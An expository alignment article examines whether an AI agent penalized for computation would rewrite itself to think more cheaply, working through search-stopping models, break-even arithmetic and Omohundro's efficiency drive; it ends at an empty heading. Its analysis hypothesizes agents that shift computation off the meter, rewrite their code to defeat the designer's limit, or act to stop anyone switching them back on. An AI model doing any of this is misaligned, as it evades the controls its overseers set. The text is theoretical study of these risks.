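# Would an AI agent charged for computation rewrite itself to think more cheaply?

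## Charging an agent for its own thinking

A computation charge is a penalty that rises with the amount of computation an agent uses. It can be part of the agent's utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, or someone outside the agent can impose it. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their designers intend, have considered such charges as a way to keep a capable agent from pursuing its goal too hard. If every further search for a better plan adds to the charge, an agent that weighs the charge against the gains will at some point stop searching.

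### Why designers might want an agent to try less hard

Much of the theory takes the expected-utility maximizer as its standard agent. Such an agent has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome o a number, and beliefs, which give every outcome a probability under each action a. It scores each action by

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

and takes the action with the highest score. Offered a 90% chance of an outcome worth 10 (and otherwise nothing) or a certain outcome worth 8, it takes the gamble, 9 against 8. Decision theorists have proved that any agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it maximized some function in this way. One axiom is that an agent preferring a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, observes how little this guarantees: the axioms put no limit on what the function rewards, and an AI system that obeyed all of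 them could still kill everyone.

Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so they give the agent a simplified goal, a proxy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has pointed out that a system optimizing an objective that depends on only some of the variables often pushes the rest to extreme values, and one of those may be something people value. In Neth's numerical example, the true value of a situation is x + y, say happiness plus beauty, and limited resources impose the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with neither quantity below zero. The best attainable point has x and y both at about 3.32. If designers tell the agent to maximize x alone, because nobody knows how to measure beauty, it drives y to zero and x to about 4.25. If the world started at x = y = 3, true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started at x = y = 2, true value rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, so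 the harm from optimizing a proxy, if any, depends on how much of the omitted value existed at the start.

A more exact goal does not necessarily help. *Edge instantiation*, a reference article on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an agent told to fill a cauldron. The designer expects it to add four buckets of water and stop. But if utility rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets score higher than four, so the agent floods the workplace. The designer then changes the goal so that utility is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise. Because the world is uncertain, the agent can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks or somebody removes water. A maximizer builds them because even this small increase raises its expected utility.

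The designer wanted mild optimization, which means pursuing a goal without searching for ever more extreme ways to score higher on it. The standard example, from the reference entry *Mild optimization*, is an agent told to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car and stops, rather than covering galaxies with pink cars or trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes the aim as a system that uses enough resources to reach its goal pretty well, with pretty high probability, through plans that are clever enough but not maximally clever.

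Two related ideas don't achieve this. A low-impact agent tries to change as little of the world as possible beyond its task, but it may try so hard to drive that impact towards zero that it exploits any flaw in the definition of impact. A satisficing agent accepts any plan that meets a fixed threshold. Taylor and colleagues imagine one that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it thinks of might be to make as many paperclips as physics allows, which would meet the threshold. A satisficer can also accept a plan to build a maximizer to do the work, because its rule doesn't favour moderate plans over extreme ones.

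Taylor and colleagues also identified a more basic obstacle. Engineers routinely add penalty terms to keep a learning system from fitting its data too closely, and a similar term against optimizing too hard would be useful. But it was not clear how to measure optimization, and they knew of nobody who had tried to penalize too much of it. Computation is an appealing stand-in because engineers can count processor operations far more easily than they can measure optimization. In the cauldron case, the step from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 0.0009 units of utility. If the agent expects to be charged more than that for the computation needed to find the extra precautions, it has no reason to search for them.

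### Kinniment's search model

An agent's own utility can include the charge only if its utility function can refer to the agent's thinking. A real agent runs on chips inside the world it acts on, and researchers call such an agent embedded. Its computations are physical events, so a utility function over states of the world can count them. Theorists often model an agent instead as though it stood outside the world, sending in actions and using no resources to think. Searching for ways to save computation also uses computation, so an embedded agent is charged for the search too.

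Megan Kinniment worked out a simple version in a post of June 2022. Her agent has the utility function

U(s, C) = U_t(s) − U_C(C)

where s is the plan it carries out, U_t(s) is what the plan achieves on the task, C is the computation spent on searching for a plan, and U_C(C) is the charge for that search. The agent begins with a default plan. It can examine further candidates one at a time, and each examination reveals exactly what the candidate would achieve. It can only carry out a plan it has examined, though it may go back to any of them. The candidates' values are independent random draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and every draw costs the same amount c. The agent knows all this.

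Suppose the best plan so far is worth v. What would one more draw add? With probability v the new plan is no better and the agent gains nothing. With probability 1 − v it is better, and it then lies on average halfway between v and 1, an improvement of (1 − v)/2. The expected gain is therefore

(1 − v) · (1 − v)/2 = (1 − v)²/2

and the draw is worth making only while this exceeds c. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives the stopping rule: quit searching once

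v > 1 − √(2c).

If c = 0.08, then 2c is 0.16, its square root is 0.4, and the threshold is 0.6. An agent with a plan worth 0.5 expects to gain 0.125 from another draw, which is more than the 0.08 charge, so it draws again. With a plan worth 0.7, it expects to gain only 0.045, so it stops and acts. An agent charged nothing keeps drawing in search of a plan worth 1, and one charged more than 0.5 per draw doesn't search at all, even if its default plan is worthless.

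To decide whether to stop, the agent only needs to compare stopping now with drawing exactly once more. It keeps its best plan, so v never falls, and the gain from a further draw never rises as the search goes on. If one more draw isn't worth its charge now, no later draw will be. The lecture notes *1B Optimal Stopping* describe the same structure in the sale of an asset. When the seller can go back to earlier offers, the best policy is a threshold, and looking one step ahead is enough to find it.

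A charge of c = 0.08 per draw makes the search mild. Each draw has a 40% chance of scoring above 0.6, where the agent stops, so an agent that starts from a worthless default examines 2.5 plans on average and is charged 0.2 in total. The score of the plan it settles on is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.6 and 1, and averages 0.8. The agent may still carry out a very high-scoring plan, but it no longer keeps searching until it finds one. If the dangerous plans are those scoring above 0.999, about 1 search in 400 ends with one of them. If draws were free, the agent would keep searching even after it had found one.

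The agent still maximizes its total utility, charge included, and to do so it has to stop at 0.6. From outside this looks like satisficing, though nobody gave the agent a threshold. Only its search over plans is mild. Kinniment saw an advantage in this, because the design does not depend on a special style of choosing that the agent might later discard (whether the charge would last through the agent's changes to itself is a separate matter). The disadvantage is that an agent that stops searching because of the charge still has reason to take any other action that raises the total, including actions that reduce the charge.

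The argument depends a good deal on plans being drawn at random, which makes extreme plans rare and slow to find. A clever agent does not choose plans at random, and its first idea might be the extreme one, as with the paperclip satisficer. The charge would then have no effect, or would even favour the extreme plan because it was quick to think of. The model also applies the charge only to choosing a plan, not to the computation needed to carry it out. Kinniment doubted that a real charge could separate the two. Charging for both would make the agent favour plans that are simple to execute, which may be harmless but makes it harder to set the degree of mildness independently.

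The charge also doesn't guarantee that the agent stops before the proxy goes wrong. Neth discusses "chill optimization", in which people let a system maximize a proxy until they notice things getting worse, and then stop it. That requires observers who can tell when things are getting worse and a system that lets itself be switched off. A charged agent can stop without either, because it stops when further thought improves the proxy too little to justify the charge. But that point has no fixed relation to the point where true value starts to fall, so somebody has to choose a value of c that makes the agent stop before then. Kinniment did not expect a straightforward version to produce stable mild optimization in real agents and offered the idea as a research direction.

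### Charging for time instead

Linda Linsefors had proposed a related penalty in January 2019. Her agent maximizes

U(T) − λT

where U is a bounded utility function evaluated on the state of the world at a single time T, and λ is a penalty rate that the engineer sets. The agent chooses T itself, as part of its plan. Since U cannot exceed its maximum, extra time eventually brings in less than it costs, and the agent never carries on past (U_max − U_min)/λ. With utility between 0 and 1 and a penalty of 0.01 an hour, that is 100 hours at the very most. A fixed deadline would be cruder, because the engineer does not know in advance when the returns will start to diminish.

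Linsefors preferred physical time to a count of computing operations, on the intuition that it leaves fewer loopholes. An agent can escape a count of its own operations by handing work to another machine, but the time that machine takes still counts. However, time is a poor measure of how much the agent computes, since a larger computer can examine more plans before the same deadline. Commenters on the post raised a similar worry, asking whether the agent wouldn't still pick the best combination of plan and finishing time. One of them added that an agent in a hurry might prefer a violent shortcut to ordering parts and waiting a few weeks for delivery.

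### Three kinds of charge

An agent can be charged for computation in different ways, which give it quite different reasons to use less. In Kinniment's model, the charge is a term in the agent's utility function, so the agent wants to use less computation as well as succeed at its task, whether or not anyone tracks how much it uses.

An operator might impose an outside charge by billing the agent for processor time from a budget it needs for its work. The agent would then have an instrumental incentive to save computation, because the money serves its goals. If it could avoid the bill without other consequences, it would have no remaining reason to think less. A training signal also comes from outside, but it acts earlier. In adaptive computation time, a method introduced by Alex Graves, a neural network outputs a probability of continuing to compute, and training penalizes the time it takes.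 This training can produce a network that halts early out of something like habit, without caring about computation, and the penalty may be gone by the time the network is in use.

A hard cap limits computation without charging for it. Makers of computer games often limit how many moves ahead a computer opponent can search, so that people have a chance against it, and Taylor and colleagues count this as a rough form of mild optimization. In the search model, an agent with a cap of four draws would use all four every time, since it isn't charged for them, and end up with a plan worth 0.8 on average. The agent charged 0.08 per draw reaches the same average value with an average of 2.5 draws, because it stops when it finds a plan that is good enough. However, the cap firmly limits the length of any one search, which the charge does not.

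The charge for examining a plan, c, is the designer's charge per unit of computation multiplied by the number of units the agent's algorithms use. The discussion so far has treated c as fixed, but the agent could lower it by using fewer units. At 0.01 a unit and eight units a plan, c is 0.08. If the agent rewrote its code to examine a plan in two units, c would fall to 0.02 without any change to the designer's charge. It might get to two units by storing old results, finding a better algorithm, or moving to different hardware. Taylor and colleagues noted that mild optimization would be much simpler if designers could build systems that do not try to modify themselves or push computation out into the world. Designers could then tune an agent's abilities to a level that is good enough and expect them to stay there. Without that assurance, would an agent charged for computation accept a one-time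 charge to reduce all its later ones, and how mild would it remain afterwards?

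## When a one-time cost for cheaper thinking pays off

An efficiency investment is a one-time cost that makes an agent's later computation cheaper without lowering its quality. The saving recurs with every task, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro based his case for a general efficiency drive on this difference between a single cost and a repeated saving. Almost any improvement pays for itself if the agent has enough work ahead. How much work is enough depends on the size of the investment, the saving per task and how long the improvement lasts.

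### Ways to buy cheaper thinking

The simplest investment is caching, which means storing the result of a computation to avoid repeating it. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) models a cache as having a storage cost, a one-time cost of filling it and a small cost for each lookup, and weighs these against how often the same question comes up. Suppose an answer takes 10,000 operations to work out, storing it costs the equivalent of 500, and looking it up costs 100. The agent had to work the answer out once anyway, so storing it adds only 500 operations, and the first reuse saves 9,900. But the agent may not know which answers it will need again. If it stores all of them and reuses each at most once, the cache pays off only if it reuses at least about one in 20.

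An agent can also do work before anybody asks for the result. Finding one name in an unsorted list of a million takes 500,000 comparisons on average. Sorting the list takes about 20 million comparisons, but afterwards the agent can find any name in about 20 by halving the list at each step. Sorting therefore saves computation after about 40 lookups. Databases build indexes for this reason, and *Constant Time with Minimal Preprocessing, a Robust and Extensive Complexity Class* (2025) points to a counterpart in artificial intelligence called knowledge compilation, which spreads the computation used in heavy preparation over all later queries. Language models can prepare in a similar way. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), models worked through background material before they received any questions about it. With few questions per piece of material, the preparation wasn't worth its cost. With more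 questions, it gave better accuracy for the same total cost.

Finding a better algorithm also takes computation up front. *SysLLMatic* (2025) used a language model to rewrite existing software to run more efficiently, then calculated how long the software would take to save as much energy and running time as the model had used. At an assumed 50 runs a day, BioJava, a library for biologists, would take 5 days to break even on energy and 8 days on time. ZXing, which reads barcodes, would take 1.6 months on energy and 7.2 months on time. An agent charged for energy could therefore break even on the same rewrite more than four times sooner than one charged for time.

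Finally, an agent can compile slow deliberation into a fast routine. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away*, did this for language-model agents that follow written instructions for recurring jobs. Such an agent normally rereads the instructions and decides on every step again, even one that only copies a value from one file to the next. In their system, the agent does the job once the slow way. A second agent then turns the record of that run into short programs and leaves only the steps that need judgment to the model. Before using the programs, the system replays them on the original job, and the second agent repairs those that fail. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) went further and trained a small model to carry out a procedure that a larger one would otherwise read in its prompt every time. The training cost $50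 to $80 and paid for itself within 500 conversations in every domain tested.

### The break-even workload

Suppose a task costs c₀ operations now and would cost c₁ after an investment of K operations. Over N tasks, the agent uses c₀N operations if it doesn't invest and K + c₁N if it does. Investing uses less when

(c₀ − c₁) · N > K.

The break-even workload, K/(c₀ − c₁), is the number of tasks at which the total savings equal the initial investment. If an investment of 1,000,000 operations reduces the operations needed per task from 10,000 to 2,000, the agent saves 8,000 on each task and breaks even at 125 tasks. It would lose 200,000 operations by investing if it had 100 tasks ahead, and save a net 7,000,000 if it had 1,000.

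Looking one step ahead was enough in Kinniment's search model, but it isn't enough here. An agent that considers only its next task would have to spend 1,000,000 operations to save 8,000, and the same is true before every later task, so it never invests. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a rule that counted only the saving on the current task, for agents that operate phone and desktop applications through the screen. An agent following this rule had the same costs as one that never compiled anything. An agent therefore has an incentive to invest only if it cares about the charges on its future work.

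It may care about them less than about present charges. Suppose the agent multiplies the saving on each successive task by a further factor δ, slightly below 1. Even if the tasks never end, the savings are then worth no more than

(c₀ − c₁) · (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (c₀ − c₁)/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0.99, the total discounted saving can't exceed 800,000 operations, so it never recovers an investment of 1,000,000. At δ = 0.995, the limit is 1,600,000, and the agent recovers the investment after 196 tasks, compared with 125 without discounting. Recovery is possible only if δ is above 0.992.

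An agent can have reason to discount future savings even if it isn't impatient. If there is a 1% chance after every task that the work ends, the agent will get 100 tasks on average, fewer than the 125 it needs. The arithmetic is the same if the work continues but the improvement has a 1% chance of breaking after each use. Ming and colleagues include a chance of breaking in their model because a program that clicks through an application can stop working when somebody redesigns its screens.

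The investment can also fail outright, and the agent pays for failed attempts too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success costs C and a failure costs F, then the expected cost of getting one working improvement is

K = C + (1/p − 1) · F.

Suppose half of all attempts fail and a failure uses as many operations as a success. The 1,000,000 operations become 2,000,000, and the break-even workload doubles to 250 tasks. A failure may use far more than a success, since the agent keeps trying to repair something that will not work. Ming and colleagues recorded 20 attempts to compile a routine, of which 11 produced a working program. With one of the three models they used, the median failed attempt used 1.7 million tokens (the units of text by which providers bill for language models) and the median successful one 259,000. If failures in the running example used 6.6 times as many operations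 as successes, the agent would need 950 tasks to break even. The failures came from different tasks than the successes, though, so part of the gap may exist only because hard tasks use more tokens. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) found a similar pattern in skills for robots and other embodied agents, where the median successful attempt cost $6.69 but each finished skill cost $55 once failures were included.

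Even so, measured break-even workloads for language-model agents can be very small. Ming and colleagues calculated that, for the successful attempts, a compiled program made up for what was spent compiling it after 1.4 to 15.5 uses, or 4.4 to 18.7 if the three slow runs from which the system learned the procedure are included. Ni and colleagues, who state the break-even condition in the same form, reported breaking even sooner. Their programs cut token use by 81% with one model and 74% with another, at about the same quality of work, and repaid the money spent on compiling them after 1.1 and 1.5 reuses. When the compiling agent had no slow run to learn from and had to work from the instructions alone, it often guessed wrongly about details such as file locations, and on 58 of 84 tasks compiling and running once used more tokens than doing the job directly.

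At the other extreme, *Amortized Optimization for Calibrating Stochastic Social Simulators* (2026) describes a method that saves about five microseconds per query, so it would take roughly 565,000 queries to make up for the time spent preparing it.

None of these experiments put a computation charge into an agent's goals and let the agent decide whether to invest; engineers made that decision. The results show that investments in repetitive work can save a lot of computation and quickly make up for the computation they use. An agent facing a charge would have a reason to look for these savings, though the search would also use computation. The results also show why the definition of an efficiency investment includes the words "of the same quality". Three of the compiled routines that Ni and colleagues tested contained fixed values from the original request and gave wrong answers when the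 request changed.

### Investing without knowing how much work is coming

An agent often can't tell whether it has 10 tasks ahead or 10,000. Computer scientists study this kind of uncertainty as the ski-rental problem, in which a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $n without knowing how many days she will ski. They judge a rule for when to buy by its competitive ratio, which is the highest possible ratio of what she pays under the rule to what she would have paid had she known the number of days.

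*Controlling Tail Risk in Online Ski-Rental* (2023) explains that if skis cost n times the daily rent, her best fixed rule is to rent until day n and then buy. Suppose renting costs $1 a day and skis cost $20. If she stops skiing before day 20, she has paid no more than necessary. If she continues, she has paid $19 in rent and $20 for the skis, which is 1.95 times the $20 she would have paid by buying them on the first day. In general the ratio is 2 − 1/n, and no fixed rule can guarantee a lower one, because the season might end on the day she buys.

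She can do better by choosing the day at random, with later days more likely than earlier ones, up to day n. No single season length is then the worst for every day she might pick. In 1990, Karlin, Manasse and colleagues proved in *Competitive Randomized Algorithms for Non-Uniform Problems* that the best ratio for such rules tends to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, if the season's length does not depend on her random choice. They were studying computing problems, including one in which a program waits for a resource that another program is using. It can keep checking, which uses processor time for as long as it waits, or it can use a fixed amount of processor time to go to sleep and be restored later.

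The agent's situation is a little easier than the skier's because an improved task still costs 2,000 operations. The agent pays those 2,000 whether or not it invests, so they add equally to the cost of any rule and of perfect foresight, which brings the ratio closer to 1. Suppose it does 125 tasks the slow way, invests, and then runs out of work. It has used 2,250,000 operations. With perfect foresight it would have used 1,250,000, so the ratio is 1.8 rather than 2. For randomized rules, Lotker, Patt-Shamir and Rawitz (2008), in *Rent, Lease or Buy*, give the bound

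(e − c₁/c₀)/(e − 1),

which is about 1.47 when c₁/c₀ is 0.2.

Lotker and colleagues were mainly interested in cases with several options, where paying more at the start lowers the running cost. For example, an agent might be able to spend 100,000 operations on a simple cache, which reduces the cost of a task from 10,000 operations to 6,000, or 1,000,000 on the full rewrite, which reduces it to 2,000. The cache recovers its cost after 25 tasks. But once the agent has it, the rewrite saves only 4,000 operations a task, so it needs 250 tasks to break even instead of 125. A cheap improvement can therefore weaken the incentive to make an expensive one.

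These ratios protect against the worst case. An expected-utility maximizer would instead use its beliefs about the workload, and it may still prefer to wait. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance of 10 tasks and a 10% chance of 2,000. The expected number is 209, so investing at once saves an average of 672,000 operations compared with never investing. The agent does better still if it handles the first 10 tasks the slow way and invests only if an eleventh arrives. It gives up the savings on those 10 tasks but avoids a wasted investment nine times out of ten, which raises the average saving to 1,492,000 operations.

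Past work can also help predict future work. Ming and colleagues built a system that, after a short initial period, expects roughly as many future tasks of a given type as it has already seen. It compiles when the predicted savings exceed the expected cost, including the cost of failures. This is close to the skier's rule, since both wait until the number of past tasks reaches the break-even workload. The system also limits total spending to 1.25 times what an agent that never compiled would have spent. In the running example, an agent with that limit and no savings from other work could not make the investment until it had done 400 tasks. In simulations based on the order of events in four real logs, the system used 17.3% fewer tokens on average than an agent that never compiled. It did worse in 3 of 12 conditions, but by no more than 3%. In one set of simulations with invented workloads,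 a version of the system kept trying to compile without checking the likely savings or the budget, and it cost 8 to 18 times as much as the full system, depending on the model.

### Why the price of computation cancels

All the sums so far have been in operations. To turn them into utility, let p be the charge per operation. Investing costs the agent pK and saves it p(c₀ − c₁)N, so its net gain is

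p · [(c₀ − c₁) · N − K].

As long as the charge per operation, p, is positive, it changes the size of the gain but not whether there is one. With 1,000 tasks ahead, the agent in the example gains 7 units of utility at a charge of one millionth of a unit per operation, and 0.07 units at a hundredth of that charge, so it invests in both cases. With 100 tasks ahead, it doesn't invest at either charge. If the workload is fixed, a designer therefore can't remove the incentive by raising or lowering the charge, unless they lower it to zero. At zero, the agent is indifferent if it has no other reason to save computation.

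A small charge for computation gives the agent only a small incentive to rewrite itself, which other considerations can outweigh. If rewriting its own code carries a risk of damage that the agent counts as a loss of 1 unit, it will do so for a gain of 7 units but not for 0.07. The size of the charge therefore matters when rewriting has a downside besides the computation it uses.

The cancellation also assumes that the charge rises in proportion to use. Suppose instead that the designer charges for the square of the operations used each hour, and that the agent does one task an hour. If the agent made the whole investment within one hour, it would need more than 10,000 tasks to repay it, so this kind of charge can discourage a sudden large investment. Spreading the work over 1,000 hours would reduce that to about 220 tasks, but the agent would have to wait 1,000 hours for the first saving.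 Doubling the charge would still not change the number of tasks needed, because it would double both the cost and the savings.

The price also stops cancelling if the agent can make the investment off the meter, so that it pays no charge for it. All that remains on the cost side is whatever the investment costs in other ways. Call this B, in units of utility. The condition becomes

p · (c₀ − c₁) · N > B,

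and a higher charge now makes the investment more attractive. If B is 0.4 units and the charge is a millionth of a unit per operation, the agent breaks even at 50 tasks. At ten times the charge, it breaks even at 5.

This can happen without any attempt to cheat. *Speculative Pre-Positioning* (2026) describes a system that uses idle time to prepare the start of its next answer. The preparation doesn't make people wait longer, but each round uses about 64 joules of energy, and when new information arrives as often as questions do, half of the rounds are wasted. An agent charged for response time would treat the preparation as uncharged, while one charged for energy would have to consider whether it was worth doing. An agent could also avoid the charge more deliberately by delegating computation. Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* notes that moving computation to where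 the penalty doesn't apply would probably score extremely well under the agent's own utility function.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. Kinniment's search model charges only for choosing a plan. If designers also charged the agent for rewriting itself, writing code that only carried out plans faster would add to its charges without reducing any of them. The charges would then give the agent no reason to write such code.

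### When the charge changes how much work is worth doing

For a fixed workload, then, the size of the charge doesn't affect whether an investment in cheaper thinking pays off. But an agent that can decline tasks will do fewer of them as the charge rises, and the fewer tasks it does, the less it gains from the investment. The following example is invented.

An agent has 1,000 possible tasks, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It knows each value in advance and does a task only if the value exceeds the charge for the computation. Let a be the charge for a task before the improvement, when it takes 10,000 operations. After the improvement, a task takes 2,000 operations, so the charge is a/5. The investment needed to make the improvement takes 1,000,000 operations, so its charge is 100a.

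If the agent doesn't invest, it does the tasks worth more than a. There are 1,000(1 − a) of these, and after paying for the computation it keeps (1 − a)/2 on average from each, so its total is 500(1 − a)². If it does invest, the same reasoning gives 500(1 − a/5)², less the 100a it paid. The gain from investing is the difference:

500(1 − a/5)² − 100a − 500(1 − a)² = 700a − 480a².

This holds for charges up to a = 1. Above that, no task is worth doing the slow way, so the agent would get nothing without investing, and the gain is simply

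500(1 − a/5)² − 100a.

| Charge for an unimproved task (a) | Tasks worth doing without the improvement | Tasks worth doing with it | Gain from investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 980 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 900 | 230 |
| 0.73 | 270 | 854 | 255 |
| 1 | 0 | 800 | 220 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 700 | 95 |
| 2 | 0 | 600 | −20 |

While the charge is low, the agent does nearly all the tasks either way, so the gain grows almost in proportion to the charge, as it would with a fixed workload. The gain peaks near a = 0.73 and falls to zero near a = 1.91.

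The peak comes where the agent would use the same amount of computation whether it invested or not, about 2.7 million operations. At lower charges, an agent that doesn't invest uses more than that, so a small increase in the charge hurts it more than it would hurt the improved version, and the advantage of investing grows. At higher charges, the unimproved agent has given up so many tasks that the improved version uses more computation in total, even though each task needs less. A further increase then hurts the improved version more. (The example keeps the computation per task fixed. An agent that can think more cheaply might also search longer on each task.)

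Between a = 1 and a = 1.91, an agent that cannot improve itself would do nothing, because even the most valuable task is worth less than the charge for the computation it needs. An agent that can improve itself would do so and then work. At a = 1.5, it is charged 150 to improve itself and then does 700 tasks at a charge of 0.3 each. The tasks bring in 245 after charges, for a net gain of 95. A designer who tested the charge on an agent that couldn't change its code would see it stop working at a = 1, and might wrongly expect the same of an agent that could.

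The thresholds depend on the numbers chosen. A larger improvement widens the range of charges at which investing is worthwhile. If the same 1,000,000 operations had reduced the computation needed for every later task to zero, the agent would have invested at any charge below a = 5.

### When the best amount of thinking is none

Above the upper threshold, neither the tasks nor the investment is worth the charge. Kinniment considers what an agent might do then by imagining one that has a fixed period to solve a series of increasingly difficult puzzles, is penalized for computation, and is rewarded at the end for the number of correct answers. If the puzzles are fairly easy, the agent solves them, checks its answers until it is confident, and then has no reason to compute further. If they are too hard or the penalty is too high, the best amount of computation is zero from the start, and the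 agent might give up as soon as it realizes this. In either case, it would do best to reduce its future computation as far as possible, which could include turning itself off.

An idle agent, unlike one that has turned itself off, still uses some computation to watch for new work. If the meter counts that computation, the agent has to weigh the charge against the chance that a worthwhile task will arrive. An agent with the charge in its own utility function gains directly from switching off, while one that only pays an operator's bill has little reason to care whether the bill continues once it expects no more worthwhile work.

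A designer might welcome this behaviour as a built-in limit, since the agent would stop by itself when it had done enough. But a charge on all future computation could also give the agent a reason to prevent anyone from switching it on again. The limit is also less reliable for an agent that can improve itself, because it will compare switching off with rewriting its code. At a = 1.5 in the example above, the agent switches itself off if it cannot change its own code, but if it can, it uses a million operations on the rewrite and goes on working.

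## The efficiency drive and what a charge adds to it

An agent may have reason to use less computation even if nobody charges it for what it uses. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving systems will tend to get more use out of each unit of resource, whatever their goals, and called this tendency the efficiency drive. If he is right, a computation charge might only strengthen an incentive the agent already has.

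### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) starts from the physical fact that everything a system does, whether computing or building, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). A robot whose only goal is to win games of chess needs all four, and so does a system whose goal is to make money or bring about world peace. Arbital's article *Instrumental convergence* explains why such different goals can lead to similar behaviour. Diamonds and paperclips have almost nothing in common, but the best way to transport energy for making diamonds is likely to resemble the best way to transport it for making paperclips.

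These resources are limited. A processor evaluating one chess position can't evaluate another at the same moment, and an hour or a joule is gone once the robot has used it. A robot that wastes them wins fewer games than it could have.

In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro expects autonomous systems to work on efficiency quickly. The robot uses resources only once to discover and install a better search algorithm, which then helps it for the rest of its life, so the sooner it makes the improvement, the more games benefit. He made a stronger claim in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), saying that a system that makes its algorithms more efficient will perform better forever.

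Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. A designer can counteract a drive by giving the system a conflicting goal, but the system then has to give up whatever the drive would have gained it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objects that the word "drive" suggests an inner urge that willpower can sometimes resist. Nobody would say that people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though most of them have good reason to. On his reading, an agent makes itself more efficient when it calculates that this serves its goals, and it has no urge to do so otherwise.

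### Dividing a limited resource

Using resources efficiently includes dividing them well. Omohundro's resource balance principle holds that the last unit of a resource should add the same expected utility wherever the system uses it. Otherwise the system could gain by moving a unit from one part to another. In the Summit talk he imagines designing a human body with limited room for the heart and lungs. If a slightly bigger heart would do more good than slightly bigger lungs, the heart should take space from the lungs until extra space would do equal good in either organ.

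Omohundro's *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) derives the principle for two programs that share a fixed amount of space, S. If the first takes T₁(s₁) seconds when it has s₁ units of space, and the second takes T₂(s₂), the aim is to minimize

T₁(s₁) + T₂(s₂), where s₁ + s₂ = S.

At the best division the two derivatives are equal, so a little more space would speed up either program by the same amount. Suppose T₁ is 400/s₁ and T₂ is 100/s₂, with 30 units of space to share. An even split takes 33.3 seconds in total. Moving one unit to the first program would speed it up by about 1.7 seconds and slow the second by about 0.5. The best division is 20 units for the first and 10 for the second, which takes 30 seconds.

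The Stanford talk also describes how a program can trade space for time. The most straightforward version of the program is in the middle of the range. Compressing it makes it smaller but slower, because the computer has to uncompress it as it runs. A programmer can instead make it larger and faster by unrolling a loop, which means writing out the repeated steps one after another so that the computer spends less time managing the repetition. With still more space, the program can store the answers to common inputs. At the far end, it is just a lookup table of answers to every possible input. The table is very fast to use, but a function of one 32-bit number needs about 4.3 billion entries, and a function of one 64-bit number needs 4.3 billion times as many. In general, each additional unit of space saves less time than the one before.

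A computation charge changes which program is best. If the meter counts processor operations and ignores memory, a charged agent should store more answers and compute fewer than an uncharged agent with the same hardware. As with any cache, it would store only the answers it expected to use often enough.

### Efficiency, acquisition and self-improvement

In the Summit talk, efficiency means doing the same tasks with the same resources but using the resources better, while acquisition means getting more of them. Omohundro's later list gives self-improvement its own heading and describes it as a complete redesign. Efficiency and self-improvement can overlap. A chess robot that installs a faster search algorithm, for example, becomes more efficient by improving itself. But an agent can also reduce the computation its later searches need by sorting somebody else's database, without changing itself.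 And an agent can improve itself while using more computation, for example by rewriting its code to play slightly better chess with ten times the computation per move.

Without a charge, acquiring more hardware and writing more efficient code can serve the same purpose. Suppose an agent can evaluate a million positions an hour and wants to evaluate two million. It could get a second computer, or it could halve the number of operations per position. If it is charged for each operation, the second computer doubles the charge per hour, while the better code leaves it unchanged. The charge therefore favours efficiency over acquiring more processors. It doesn't discourage the agent from acquiring memory, or anything else it could use in place of computation.

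Bostrom divides the common instrumental goals differently. His list includes cognitive enhancement, which means becoming more rational and intelligent, and technological perfection, which at its simplest means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into valued outputs. For a software agent, technological perfection includes algorithms that run its mental functions faster on the same hardware, so most efficiency investments fall under that goal.

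Bostrom notes some exceptions. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and it may prefer to have less if intelligence takes up time or storage. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. New technology also takes resources beyond those needed to obtain it, because the agent has to learn to use it and fit it in with what it already has. Even an agent with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if it had no use for it, if development took too many resources, or if it cared very little about the distant future. Each of these reasons can also keep an agent below the break-even workload for cheaper thinking.

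*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts part of Omohundro's case into mathematics. Its model universe consists of regions, each in some state. The agent has a set of resources that determine what it can do in each region, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of one term for each region, measured at the end, and it follows the sequence of actions that maximizes this sum. A "cheap lunch" is a sequence of actions that returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels do when they generate the energy that went into making them.

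Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region where a cheap lunch is available. If the resources it would gain there allow a better outcome elsewhere than it could otherwise reach, then every optimal strategy includes an action that takes resources from that region. This is also true if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

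These theorems are about acquiring resources, but the model can also represent an agent that builds better machines to get more out of the same materials, because it can treat a technology as a resource that makes new actions possible. It can't represent an agent that learns to think with less computation, because the agent isn't embedded in the universe and finds its best strategy without using any resources. A designer could add a region containing a meter and make the agent's utility fall as the reading rose, but the agent's own thinking would never change the reading. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge both limits of the model and suggest that modeling an agent with bounded abilities might reveal further incentives, such as one to acquire computing power.

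### When the charge creates the incentive

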